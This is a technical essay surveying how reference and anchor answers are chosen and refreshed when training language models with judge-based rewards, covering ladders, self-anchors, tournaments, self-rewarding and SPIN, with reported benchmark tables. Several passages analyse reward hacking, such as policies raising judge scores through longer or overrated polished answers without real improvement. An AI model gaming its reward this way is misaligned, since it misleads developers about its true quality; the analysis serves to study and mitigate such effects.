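Published training runs on research reports don't appear to replace their references with outputs from newly released models. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained open research agents against reports by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but generated each reference only once. Updating these references would be a fairly small job, because the reinforcement learning stage used only 269 open-ended tasks.

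In early trials, Xie and colleagues rewarded wins, ties and losses against a report from a new, stronger frontier model. The judge returned a loss in nearly all cases, which is direct evidence that an anchor for research reports can be too strong. The ladder approach would start with weaker reports, but they kept the strong ones and gave partial credit, using the ratio s / (s + r) from RACE and converting it into five reward levels.

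| Ratio | Rollout's marks as a share of the anchor's | Reward level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90–100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82–90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74–82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

Refreshing the anchor barely changes the advantages when the reward is a plain ratio, but it matters again with these levels because every report at or above parity gets 1. Suppose three rollouts are marked 7.0, 7.6 and 8.0 and the anchor is marked 7.0. All three get the full reward. If a newer model supplies an anchor marked 8.0 and the rollouts' marks don't change, they get 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A developer using this reward would therefore need new references once most rollouts reach parity.

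### What a stronger model adds

A stronger model's answer gives the judge something to compare with, which raised benchmark averages by about four points in one study of chat training. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with different rewards. Rewarding wins over GPT-4o's answers gave benchmark averages of 39.94 for the Llama model and 66.97 for the Qwen model, compared with 35.79 and 62.99 when the judge graded each answer alone. But grading each answer against a written rubric for its prompt gave 40.11 and 67.08, so a good description of what the answer should contain was as useful as a GPT-4o answer.

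Comparing outputs with references can also teach a policy things that imitating the references can't. When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter writing model directly on the high-quality references, its average score fell from 82.17 to 82.00. Reinforcement learning with the ladder raised it to 84.49. The model had already learned from thousands of writing examples, and more of them apparently didn't help.

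A reference can also make a weak judge more accurate. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to choose the better of two answers, and compared the choices with human preferences on five datasets. The models agreed with people 79.1% of the time when they were given a GPT-4o answer as a reference and instructions on how to use it, compared with 73.7% for the paper's best prompt of the same kind without a reference.

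The instructions mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote the reference. With a simpler prompt, the judges were right 73.3% of the time when they wrote their own references and 74.0% when GPT-4o wrote them. A developer who refreshes references to improve judging should probably look at the judge's instructions first. Unlike in anchor training, the reference here helps the judge compare two other answers and isn't itself being compared.

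### Errors, style and the judge's taste

A stronger model's mistakes can enter the reward through the same instructions. Shi and colleagues' prompt tells the judge that the reference is factually correct, asks it to check the candidates' facts against the reference, and discourages content that goes beyond it. This works well on average for short chat answers, but it could be harmful for research reports. If the reference had the wrong premium income for an insurer, the judge would penalize a report with the right figure. It might also penalize a report for covering a lawsuit that the reference missed.

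Xie and colleagues add an external check to limit such problems. A model fetches the pages that a report cites and determines the share of citations whose page supports the claim. The full reward is

R = 0.75 × level + 0.25 × level × share supported

This gives the policy a reason to cite accurately even when the anchor doesn't. But its weight is modest, since a report at parity with no supported citations gets 0.75, the same as a report one level lower with perfect citations. The check covers only the policy's report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the tasks, grading criteria and references, so if the model misses an important aspect of a topic, all three may leave it out.

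A policy can also beat a stronger model through style. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training against the fixed 32-billion-parameter opponent raised the win rate by almost 18 points, but by only 2 after correcting for length. Much of the improvement therefore came from longer answers, even though any answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's received zero reward. This problem may be worse in research reports, where extra length can look like thoroughness.

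Which model counts as stronger can depend on who judges. In *POLARIS*, a study of story writing, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards from Gemini 3 Flash. When the same judge compared stories in pairs, it rated the trained model 134 Elo points above a Qwen model three times its size, which implies a win rate of about 68%. Human readers in a blind test found the two about equal. A developer who used the judge's ranking to pick the next anchor would have replaced the larger model's stories with the smaller one's, with no improvement for readers.

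### When no stronger model exists

The developer of the best available model can't use a stronger one, but models of similar strength can still help if they do better than its own on some prompts. In the first round of *Arena Learning*, Luo and colleagues trained one version with answers from two strong opponents and another that also had answers from the much weaker OpenChat-3.5. The second version's rating was 22 points higher, which suggests choosing anchors prompt by prompt, not by overall rank. However, the policy was weaker than OpenChat at that stage, so the result doesn't show that a leading model would benefit as much from its rivals.

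References can also come from human writing. Shi and colleagues found that human-written references improved even GPT-4o as a judge. Rajendhran and colleagues added a published human story to each GRPO group, alongside five of the policy's own. They left the human story out of the group's mean and standard deviation, so it didn't affect the other stories' advantages. It got its own advantage, scaled to at most 40% of the normal size, which drew the policy towards the human text. The method needs a human example for every prompt, and they bought 100 anthologies to obtain about 1,400.

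Experts could write research reports for the same purpose, but each prompt would cost much more, and a judge might not recognize the reports' value. In the *POLARIS* comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash rated GPT-5.4's stories 110 Elo points above the published human stories, so a ladder sorted by that judge would generally have placed the human stories lower.

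## How are references replaced with outputs of the policy being trained?

A policy can supply its own anchors, which keeps them near its current level without a stronger model or a human writer. The anchor can be an output from a slightly older copy of the policy, the best report the policy has written so far, or another rollout in the same group. Only using another rollout seems to have been tried on research reports. The evidence on older copies comes from image editing, and there is almost no evidence on using the policy's best report so far.

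### An averaged copy of the policy

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneReward*, trained models to edit part of an image, for example to fill a masked area from a description. At each step the policy and a second model, which supplies the anchor, both edit the same image. A judge trained on human preferences then says whether the policy's version is better in one respect, such as structure or aesthetics. The reward is P(yes), the probability that the judge gives to the answer "yes". Training minimizes

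loss = max(0, λ − P(yes))

where λ is a cap on the reward. If λ were 0.9, a P(yes) of 0.6 would give a loss of 0.3, and anything from 0.9 upwards would give zero. Beyond the cap the policy has nothing more to gain, which is meant to discourage reward hacking, i.e. raising the judge's score without improving the image.

In the main version of the method, the anchor model is the policy as it was before training. In the dynamic version, it follows the policy. After each step, every weight in the anchor model changes according to

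anchor model ← τ × anchor model + (1 − τ) × policy

This is an exponential moving average, and τ sets how far it lags behind the policy. Gong and colleagues don't give their value of τ. With τ = 0.99, half of the average would come from the latest 69 versions of the policy. They call the averaged copy the reference model, but it only produces anchors, and their loss has no KL penalty.

They give two reasons for the change. First, anchors from a weak model are too easy to beat, which can lead to reward hacking. Second, the main version already keeps an averaged copy of the policy, so using that copy as the anchor model means holding two models in memory instead of three.

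The evidence that the dynamic anchor works is one row of sample images, which Gong and colleagues describe as highly competitive. Their measured results are for a model trained against a fixed anchor, its own starting point. In a study, 40 participants rated 69% of that model's fills as usable, compared with 52% for the best competitor. Nobody appears to have measured how the dynamic anchor compares with the fixed one.

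Moving the anchor also changes what the cap limits. With a fixed anchor, training stops pushing the policy to increase its lead once that lead reaches the cap, which limits how far the policy can optimize for the judge's preferences. When newer outputs from the policy replace the anchor, the lead shrinks and the pressure returns. The cap then limits only the policy's lead over its own recent outputs, so errors that the judge scores highly could build up.

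For research reports, the averaged copy would have to carry out a full research session for every prompt. If the policy writes eight rollouts per prompt, that makes nine sessions instead of eight. OneReward trains by passing gradients from the judge back through the image. This isn't possible with text and web searches, so a developer would probably use P(yes) as an ordinary reward in GRPO.

### The best report so far

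The policy's best report on each prompt can serve as the anchor until a new one beats it. Suppose the stored report on the ten insurers dates from step 100, and the prompt comes up again at step 600. The policy writes eight new reports, and the judge compares each with the stored one. If any win, the best of them becomes the new anchor.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, considered a similar design for creative writing, in which the best answer from an earlier group becomes the next anchor. They rejected it because the stored answer soon becomes too weak as the policy improves. Their judge also compares only two texts at a time, so finding the best of a group would have required extra steps. They report no measurements of this design, and no other published study appears to have trained a model this way.

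A stored best report can be too strong or too weak. If the policy hasn't improved since it wrote 40 reports on a prompt, and the judge is perfect, a new report has a 1 in 41 chance of beating the best of them, and there is an 83% chance that all eight new reports would lose to it. If the policy has improved a lot, nearly all eight would beat it. In *Tournament-GRPO*, each pass through the training prompts took 500 to 600 steps, so a stored report would be at least that many updates old on average when its prompt came up again.

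Judge errors are a bigger problem here than with a ladder of stronger models. A mistaken win on the ladder brings in a harder anchor, but here it replaces a good report with a worse one. If the judge is wrong one time in ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight worse reports will displace the stored one. Requiring each winner to win a second comparison would cut that to about 8% if the two errors were independent. If they are not, the stored report may be the one that the judge overrates most.

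### A rollout from the same group

Jia and colleagues settled on taking the anchor from the group of answers being scored. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, the algorithm picks one at random as the anchor, and the judge compares the others with it. An answer that beats the anchor gets an advantage of +1, and any other answer gets −1. The anchor is always up to date and needs no extra generation.

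Using a single anchor is attractive because it takes only 15 comparisons for a group of 16, while comparing every pair takes 120. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes the method as keeping the signal quality of pairwise comparison with fewer comparisons. In theory, though, the method loses some of the signal, because two answers that both beat the anchor get the same reward. With eight rollouts and a perfect judge, a random anchor gives different rewards to the two answers in a third of the pairs among the other seven, on average. When the anchor is the best or worst of the group, which happens one time in four, all seven get the same reward.

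Jia and colleagues discard groups with too few wins or too few losses. With 16 answers, they keep groups with 4 to 12 wins. If the judge were perfect, this filter would discard 44% of groups, because a random anchor often ranks near the top or bottom. If the judge guessed, it would discard only about 2%, since guesses usually split fairly evenly. The filter therefore doesn't distinguish useful splits from random ones.

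The method improved writing. In a human evaluation on 166 prompts, people preferred the trained model's answer 47 times and the answer from the same model before reinforcement learning 13 times. Compared with a model trained with GRPO and a conventional reward model, the method's model was preferred 28 times to 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Those two models also differed in both the judge and the algorithm used in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the anchor's effect.

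In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared a random anchor with other ways of judging the same kind of group. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 1,000 prompts and had it judge its own answers. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
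|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Each answer graded alone | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| One random anchor | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs of rollouts gave better results on every measure than comparing them with one random anchor, though the difference in creative writing is within the margin of error. On hard prompts, training with the random anchor brought no improvement. But the random anchor requires fewer judgments. With eight rollouts and both orders of presentation, it takes 14, while comparing all pairs takes 56.

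*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses as its anchor the output that the policy produces when it always picks the most probable next word, rather than a random output. This anchor is meant to be a stable, typical example of the policy's work. The judge scores each of the other rollouts alongside it, and the scores determine a ranking. In a variant called seeded single elimination, this ranking only sets the draw for a knockout tournament, which pairs the top seed with the bottom seed and so on. Each rollout's final rank becomes its reward.

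These methods were tested on travel planning with eight rollouts per group. The win rates below are measured against a fixed set of plans from closed commercial models.

| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Anchor, then knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

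The anchor method's average is clearly lower than the knockout's, almost entirely because of one of the five kinds of task. On searches for nearby places, the anchor method won 41.3% and the knockout 69.9%. On the other four, the anchor method averaged 24.4% and the knockout 23.2%. With 50 test questions per task, these results are fairly weak evidence that a single anchor performs much worse than a knockout.

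### Tournaments on research reports

No published study appears to have trained a research agent against stored reports and then replaced them with the policy's own. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a judge that scores each report against preset criteria. The closest design with results on research reports compares reports within a group.

*Tournament-GRPO* has the policy write eight reports on a question, then shuffles them and splits them into groups of two or four. A judge picks the better half of each group, and each winner gets a point and advances to the next round. The tournament can run several times with new draws, and the points, rescaled to between 0 and 1, become the reward. A separate reward covers correct formatting.

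The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was a 72-billion-parameter one. The researchers tried ten tournament settings, which differed in group size and number of repetitions. They used the training judge to evaluate the results on DeepResearch Bench, where a score of 50 means parity.

| Reward during training | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.13 | – |
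| One overall grade per report | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One grade per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| One grade per criterion, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament, lowest of ten settings | 41.17 | 46.04 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.15 | 51.81 |
| Tournament, highest of ten settings | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The headline improvement of 4.52 points is the gap at step 1,100 between the best tournament and all pairs. The lead over the best baseline, GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes several rewards separately, is 4.38 points. Even this comparison favors the tournament, because its best setting was chosen from ten using the benchmark itself, while each baseline had one run. The average tournament leads GDPO by 1.1 points, and four of the ten settings finished below GDPO.

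It's also unclear why a tournament would beat all pairs. Two repetitions of the tournament use 14 comparisons, half as many as all pairs, yet scored almost five points higher at step 600. Zhang and colleagues found all pairs marginally ahead of their best tournament. More repetitions didn't reliably help. With groups of two at step 600, three repetitions scored 52.28 and four scored 46.33. Since each result is from a single training run, chance probably explains some of these differences.

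The results were more encouraging when the researchers rescored step-600 models trained with groups of four, using a Qwen3 judge not involved in training. The tournament models scored 38.64 to 43.06, all above the 35.50 for all pairs. But the new judge rated every model well below the references, whereas the training judge had rated the best of these models almost level with them, at 49.99.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on research questions, with the seeded knockout as the reward. It produced a valid answer to 99% of the 100 test questions and won 64.3% of the comparisons with fixed outputs from closed models. An agent trained with GRPO on individual grades won 25.2%, but it produced a valid answer only 17% of the time, so its win rate is based on about 17 answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from finishing the task more often. The knockout judge also received the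 agent's reasoning and tool calls, whereas the judge for the GRPO agent received only the final answer, so ranking may not explain the whole gap.

### Why a win rate near 50% is not enough

Saturation is rarest when the policy wins half its comparisons, and anchors from the policy itself tend to produce win rates near 50%. But a 50% win rate can mean either that half the rollouts are clearly better than the anchor and half are clearly worse, or that all of them are about as good as the anchor and the judge is picking at random.

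In the following illustration, the judge's estimate of the difference between two reports is the true difference plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.78 marks out of ten.

| True quality gap | Judge picks the better report | Right minus wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 marks | 90% | 80 |
| 0.5 marks | 74% | 48 |
| 0.2 marks | 60% | 20 |
| 0.1 marks | 55% | 10 |

One group of eight reports on the insurers might have four that are a full mark better than the anchor and four that are a full mark worse. In another group of eight, the gaps might be only 0.1 marks. Both groups have an expected win rate of 50%, and neither is likely to saturate, but the judge makes 0.8 mistakes on average in the first group and 3.6 in the second. If each group ends with four wins and four losses, GRPO gives the winners +1 and the losers −1 in both, so the second group's nearly random verdicts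 produce an equally large update.

Accuracy this low is realistic for difficult comparisons. The judge that Jia and colleagues used for training agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of pairs in one writing test and 54.8% in another. Zhang and colleagues had a judge grade the same set of outputs repeatedly, and the grades for a single output varied about as much as the grades for different outputs. They argue that this problem gets worse during training because the rollouts become more alike. Their example covers only one question, and the judge graded each output individually. Direct comparison may be steadier, but it can't identify the better output when two are equally good.

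Asking the judge eight times and taking the majority vote raised Jia and colleagues' figure only from 57.5% to 59.2%. It would have reached about 66% if the errors had been independent. The judge evidently repeats many of its mistakes, or at least its preferences differ consistently from those of the people who labelled the pairs.

In role-play training, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, neither answer contributes to the update. This removes verdicts that depend only on position, but it does much less about random errors. If a judge is right 55% of the time and its errors in the two orders are independent, the rule discards about half the pairs and raises accuracy on the rest to only about 60%.

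A larger gap between the anchor and the rollouts would make the verdicts more reliable but also bring them closer to saturation. Training requires real variation among the rollouts, with the anchor somewhere in the middle. Replacing the anchor can correct its position, but it can't create that variation.

### Why a moving win rate doesn't measure progress

A win rate against a fixed anchor keeps the same meaning as long as the judge stays the same. If the anchor changes, quality can rise, stay flat or fall while the win rate stays the same. In the invented runs below, the anchor is always the previous version of the policy, and quality starts at 7.0. The judge has the same random error as before, so an apparent lead of 0.1 marks gives a win rate of 55%.

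| Change at each refresh | Win rate against newest anchor | Win rate against first anchor after ten refreshes | True quality after ten refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rises by 0.1 | 55% | 90% | 8.0 |
| Nothing changes, but the judge favours the policy's position by 0.1 | 55% | 55% | 7.0 |
| Polish that the judge overrates adds 0.1 to its marks | 55% | 90% | 7.0 |
| Quality falls by 0.1, but polish adds 0.2 to the judge's marks | 55% | 90% | 6.0 |

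Keeping the first anchor for evaluation identifies the run in which nothing changed. It can't distinguish the other three, because the judge scores them as equally improved. Telling them apart requires an external check, such as verifying the premium figures against the insurers' accounts.

With an averaged copy as the anchor, the win rate mostly reflects how fast the policy is changing. If a good policy stops improving, the copy catches up and the win rate drifts back to 50%. If the policy gets worse, the win rate falls below 50% for a while, then rises again as the copy gets worse too, which would look like a recovery to a developer who saw only the later part of the curve.

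*Tournament-GRPO* uses the benchmark rather than the reward curve to judge whether training has converged, because rewards within a group only rank its reports. In one run with groups of two and three repetitions, the policy's score against the fixed references fell from 52.28 at step 600 to 47.81 at step 1,100, while each knockout between eight reports still awarded seven points.

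## What do self-rewarding and iterative preference training show about old and new comparison answers?

The most direct evidence on keeping an old comparison answer comes from preference training, where the policy learns from a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt. Researchers have tried refreshing the chosen answer, the rejected answer or both between rounds. They worked with chat answers and short benchmark questions, so any lessons apply to research reports only by analogy.

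### Refreshing both answers, or only one

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B on its own judgments. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring. In each round, the model then wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each out of five, averaging three attempts. They paired the highest-scoring answer, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring, as rejected, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The resulting model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

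The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after the first round and to 20.44% after the second. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They expected the gains to level off eventually, but stopped after two rounds.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, introduced SPIN, in which only the rejected answer changes. The chosen answers come from an existing dataset, and the rejected answers come from the model itself. SPIN needs no judge because it assumes that the dataset answer is always better. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with gains of 2.66 points in the first round,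 1.32 in the second, and about 1.04 in the last two combined.

SPIN's training signal disappears by design once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the dataset's, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed dataset limits the model's performance. From the second round on, they mixed the previous round's rejected answers with the new ones, so some of the comparison answers were a round old.

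### Why similar answers teach less

In self-rewarding training, the chosen and rejected answers both come from the current model, so they improve together. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of this training on Llama3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from every round so that changes in the model's own judging could not distort the comparison. The gap between chosen and rejected scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more alike.

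The DPO update explains why this matters. For one pair, it changes the model in the direction

β × (1 − σ(m)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, ∇ log π is the change to the model that would make the answer more likely, and β is a constant set to 0.1 in these experiments. The margin m measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer than the reference policy does, and the logistic function σ converts m to a number between 0 and 1. At the start of a round the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so m is 0 and the factor 1 − σ(m) is 0.5 for every pair. As the policy learns a pair, m grows and the factor falls, reaching 0.12 at m = 2.

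Similarity between the answers affects the part in square brackets. If two reports on the insurers describe the same lawsuit in nearly the same words, raising the probability of one description and lowering that of the other almost cancel out. If the answers are identical, the bracket is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's representations of the two answers, though their proof treats text as if it varied continuously. The mechanism is plausible, but they haven't measured it directly, since they report the score gap and the similarity but not the size of the gradient.

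Two reports can deserve the same score and still differ in structure and sources, so a narrow score gap is a different problem from similar wording. In that case the bracket is large, and DPO makes a full-sized update towards whichever report the judge happened to prefer. GRPO has the same weakness when the policy and its anchor are equally good.

### An old rejected answer and a newer chosen one

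Wang and colleagues widen the gap from both sides. One round of their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer.
3. The initial model's lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected answer, provided that it scores below the current model's lowest. Otherwise the current model's lowest becomes the rejected answer.
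4. DPO trains a temporary next model on these pairs.
5. The temporary model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same.
6. DPO trains the current model on the revised pairs, starting again from where it was before step 4. The result is the current model for the next round.

The initial model never changes, but it writes new answers in each round because the prompts are new. In the first round it is the same as the current model, so it supplies the rejected answer about half the time. If the current model's answers later become one standard deviation better on average, with the same spread, and the scores are accurate, the initial model supplies the rejected answer on about 88% of prompts.

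Part of the wider gap comes from having more answers to choose from. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of seven answers are 2.70 standard deviations apart on average. Keeping the same best answer but choosing the worst from those seven plus seven more from the same model raises the average gap to 3.06. Wang and colleagues don't report results using 14 answers from the current model, which would separate the benefit of old answers from the benefit of a larger pool.

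| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Current model's best | Current model's worst | Current model |
| SPIN | Fixed dataset answer | Model's own recent answer | None |
| Old rejected answers only | Current model's best | Usually the initial model's worst | Current model |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | Best from the current or temporary model | Usually the initial model's worst | Current model |

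### Most of the gain comes with the old answers

The temporary model adds a second training run to each round, so two rounds of the full method take as many runs as four rounds of the simpler ones. The table gives results for Llama3.1-8B, and GPT-4o judged both benchmarks.

| Training | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 |
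| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 |
| Old rejected answers only | 2 | 19.69% | 20.96% | 10.2 |
| Old rejected answers only | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% | 13.4 |
| Both changes | 1 | 19.07% | 20.48% | 11.3 |
| Both changes | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% | 14.6 |

With old rejected answers, the model needed two rounds to reach the win rate that self-rewarding reached in four. After four rounds it led self-rewarding by 9.37 points. The full method led by 9.75, so old answers account for about 96% of its advantage. The remaining 0.38 points are well within the sampling error of about 1.6 points for a win rate near 29% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

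The temporary model contributes a larger share of the gain after controlling for length. By that measure, the full method beat self-rewarding by 8.02 points, and old rejected answers alone account for 5.81 of those points, or 72%. Correcting for length matters because the average answer grew from 1,324 characters before preference training to 1,882 with self-rewarding and 2,063 with the full method. Old rejected answers may encourage this growth, because the initial model writes the shortest answers and pairs that reject them may teach the policy to write longer ones.

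The methods use the same number of training runs but generate different numbers of answers. If self-rewarding samples seven answers per prompt, adding old rejected answers raises the number to 14, and adding the temporary model raises it to 21. The extra answers take little compute in chat but would take a lot for research reports. A developer who reused the same prompts could at least store the initial model's reports instead of generating them again.

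The full method also beat self-rewarding on other models, but the margins varied widely. On Qwen2.5-7B, its length-controlled win rate was 34.01%, compared with 21.53% for self-rewarding. On Llama3.1-70B, the rates were 38.70% and 35.57%. On Llama3.2-3B, the full method more than doubled the plain win rate, from 3.42% to 8.20%, but barely changed the length-controlled rate, from 3.37% to 3.41%. Wang and colleagues tested old rejected answers without the temporary model only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the estimate of each change's contribution depends on that one model.

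Benchmarks with known answers provide an external check. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.3% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems after the full method, compared with 55.0% after self-rewarding. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 54.4%, compared with 51.8%. On the HumanEval programming test, it scored 26.2%, compared with 23.8%, a difference of four problems. These gains are small, but they suggest that the full method raised chat scores without reducing accuracy.

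### A stronger outside judge

Wang and colleagues also had AutoJ, an existing judge model with 6-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, judge answers instead of the policy. The larger version raised self-rewarding's plain win rate about as much as using old rejected answers had.

| Judge during training | Self-rewarding, win rate | Self-rewarding, length-controlled | Both changes, win rate | Both changes, length-controlled |
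|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 19.69% | 19.92% | 29.44% | 27.94% |
| AutoJ-6B | 22.36% | 20.95% | 28.57% | 22.30% |
| AutoJ-13B | 28.94% | 19.59% | 35.40% | 19.87% |

AutoJ-13B also did better than self-judging on Arena-Hard, scoring 22.4 against 14.6 under the full method. But its lead on AlpacaEval disappeared after the length correction. In the second round of the full method with AutoJ-13B as judge, the plain win rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40% while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%. The judge probably scored long answers higher, so the policy learned to write them. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers makes both the good and bad preferences of the judge easier to learn.

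A fixed outside judge can also limit the damage from wrong training labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted some of the labels. After the first round, quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the model judged itself, but by only 0.1 points with a frozen judge.

The theory of self-rewarding doesn't settle whether self-judging improves answer quality. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model, whose influence shrinks exponentially. However, the reward in their analysis is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. Success means assigning a high probability to its own most likely answer, so a model that is confidently wrong would also succeed.

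### Do other experiments agree?

No independent repetition of the Llama experiment seems to exist, but two other teams tested related designs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, added an old answer to SPIN. Their loss has two parts:

loss = ℓ(log π(dataset answer) − log π(recent answer)) + 0.1 × ℓ(log π(recent answer) − log π(initial answer))

The function ℓ decreases as the difference inside it grows, so the policy learns to prefer the dataset answer to its own recent answer, and its recent answer to one from the initial model. When recent answers become as good as the dataset's, the first comparison provides little training signal, but the second still provides some. The initial model generates its answers only once.

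After five rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.47 on ten benchmarks with the second part of the loss and 41.79 without it. Nearly half the difference comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. A program can check the answers on all ten benchmarks, so the gain does not depend on a language-model judge. But the loss relies on the assumption that recent answers are better than old ones, and no judge checks this. If a round made the policy worse, the second part would still favour the worse answers.

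*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reversed SPIN's design by fixing the rejected answer and refreshing the chosen one. The rejected answers were ChatGPT replies that GPT-4 identified as having dissatisfied real users. In each round, the current policy wrote a new chosen answer to the same prompt after seeing the user's complaint. The paper compared this method with SPIN and with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes both answers but sees the complaint only when writing the chosen one. The table shows results for two Qwen2.5 models after two rounds on similar amounts of data. WildBench is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

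| Training | 7B, WildBench | 7B, length-controlled AlpacaEval | 14B, WildBench | 14B, length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for all three | 49.11 | 42.06 | 54.93 | 45.78 |
| SPIN | 37.86 | 29.00 | 44.04 | 30.91 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.94 | 40.14 | 56.63 | 47.28 |
| DRIFT | 51.06 | 41.49 | 57.59 | 43.48 |

DRIFT, which keeps its rejected answers fixed, scored highest on WildBench with both models. In a longer run with the smaller model, its score rose to 52.47 in the fourth round and fell to 51.22 in the fifth, while the other two methods peaked in the first. Its length-controlled results were less favourable. It finished slightly below its starting point with the smaller model, and below both its starting point and iterative DPO with the larger one.

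DRIFT's old answers also differ from those in Temporal Self-Rewarding, because another model wrote them and real users found fault with them. The benefit may come from the users' complaints as much as from keeping the answers fixed. Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the expected training signal stays above zero, but only assuming that enough pairs remain distinct and that the policy hasn't yet learned to separate them. Keeping the rejected answers fixed doesn't guarantee that these assumptions hold.

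### Evidence that the chosen answer matters more

The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers may matter less than these experiments suggest. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which they controlled the quality of each answer. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by using worse rejected answers with the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

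Both results can be right. Even the narrow gaps in Pan and colleagues' pairs were clear differences in quality, whereas self-rewarding training had shrunk its gap ninefold. Pan and colleagues agree that DPO learns little when the two answers are nearly the same, and argue that widening the gap has limited value once it is large enough. They also trained for only one round. Over several rounds a small benefit can build up, because a policy that learns more in one round writes better answers to use as the chosen ones in the next. Temporal Self-Rewarding gained 5.81 length-controlled points from old answers over four rounds, an average of about 1.5 per round, which is close to the effect Pan and colleagues found in one.

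They also show mathematically that SPIN, which pairs fixed chosen answers with fresh rejected ones, is nearly equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers when β is small. In their experiments, the two methods scored 19.0 and 18.7 on one dataset and 37.6 and 35.8 on another. This may explain SPIN's poor results in the DRIFT comparison, where its fixed chosen answers were ChatGPT replies that users had liked. The newer Qwen models may already have written better answers, so that imitating the replies made the models worse. A fixed reference report would carry the same risk if used as a chosen answer, but less risk as an anchor, because the policy doesn't learn to reproduce an anchor.

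### From rejected answers to report anchors

The policy learns to avoid a rejected answer, whereas an anchor only affects the rewards of other reports. An old report on the insurers may contain correct premium figures and well-chosen sources. If it is the rejected answer, DPO lowers the probability of that material too, except where the chosen report also contains it. Using the old report as an anchor avoids this particular risk. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers can fall together, with the rejected answer dominating the update. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) warns that a wide margin between the two answers can hide a loss of behaviour that was correct before training.

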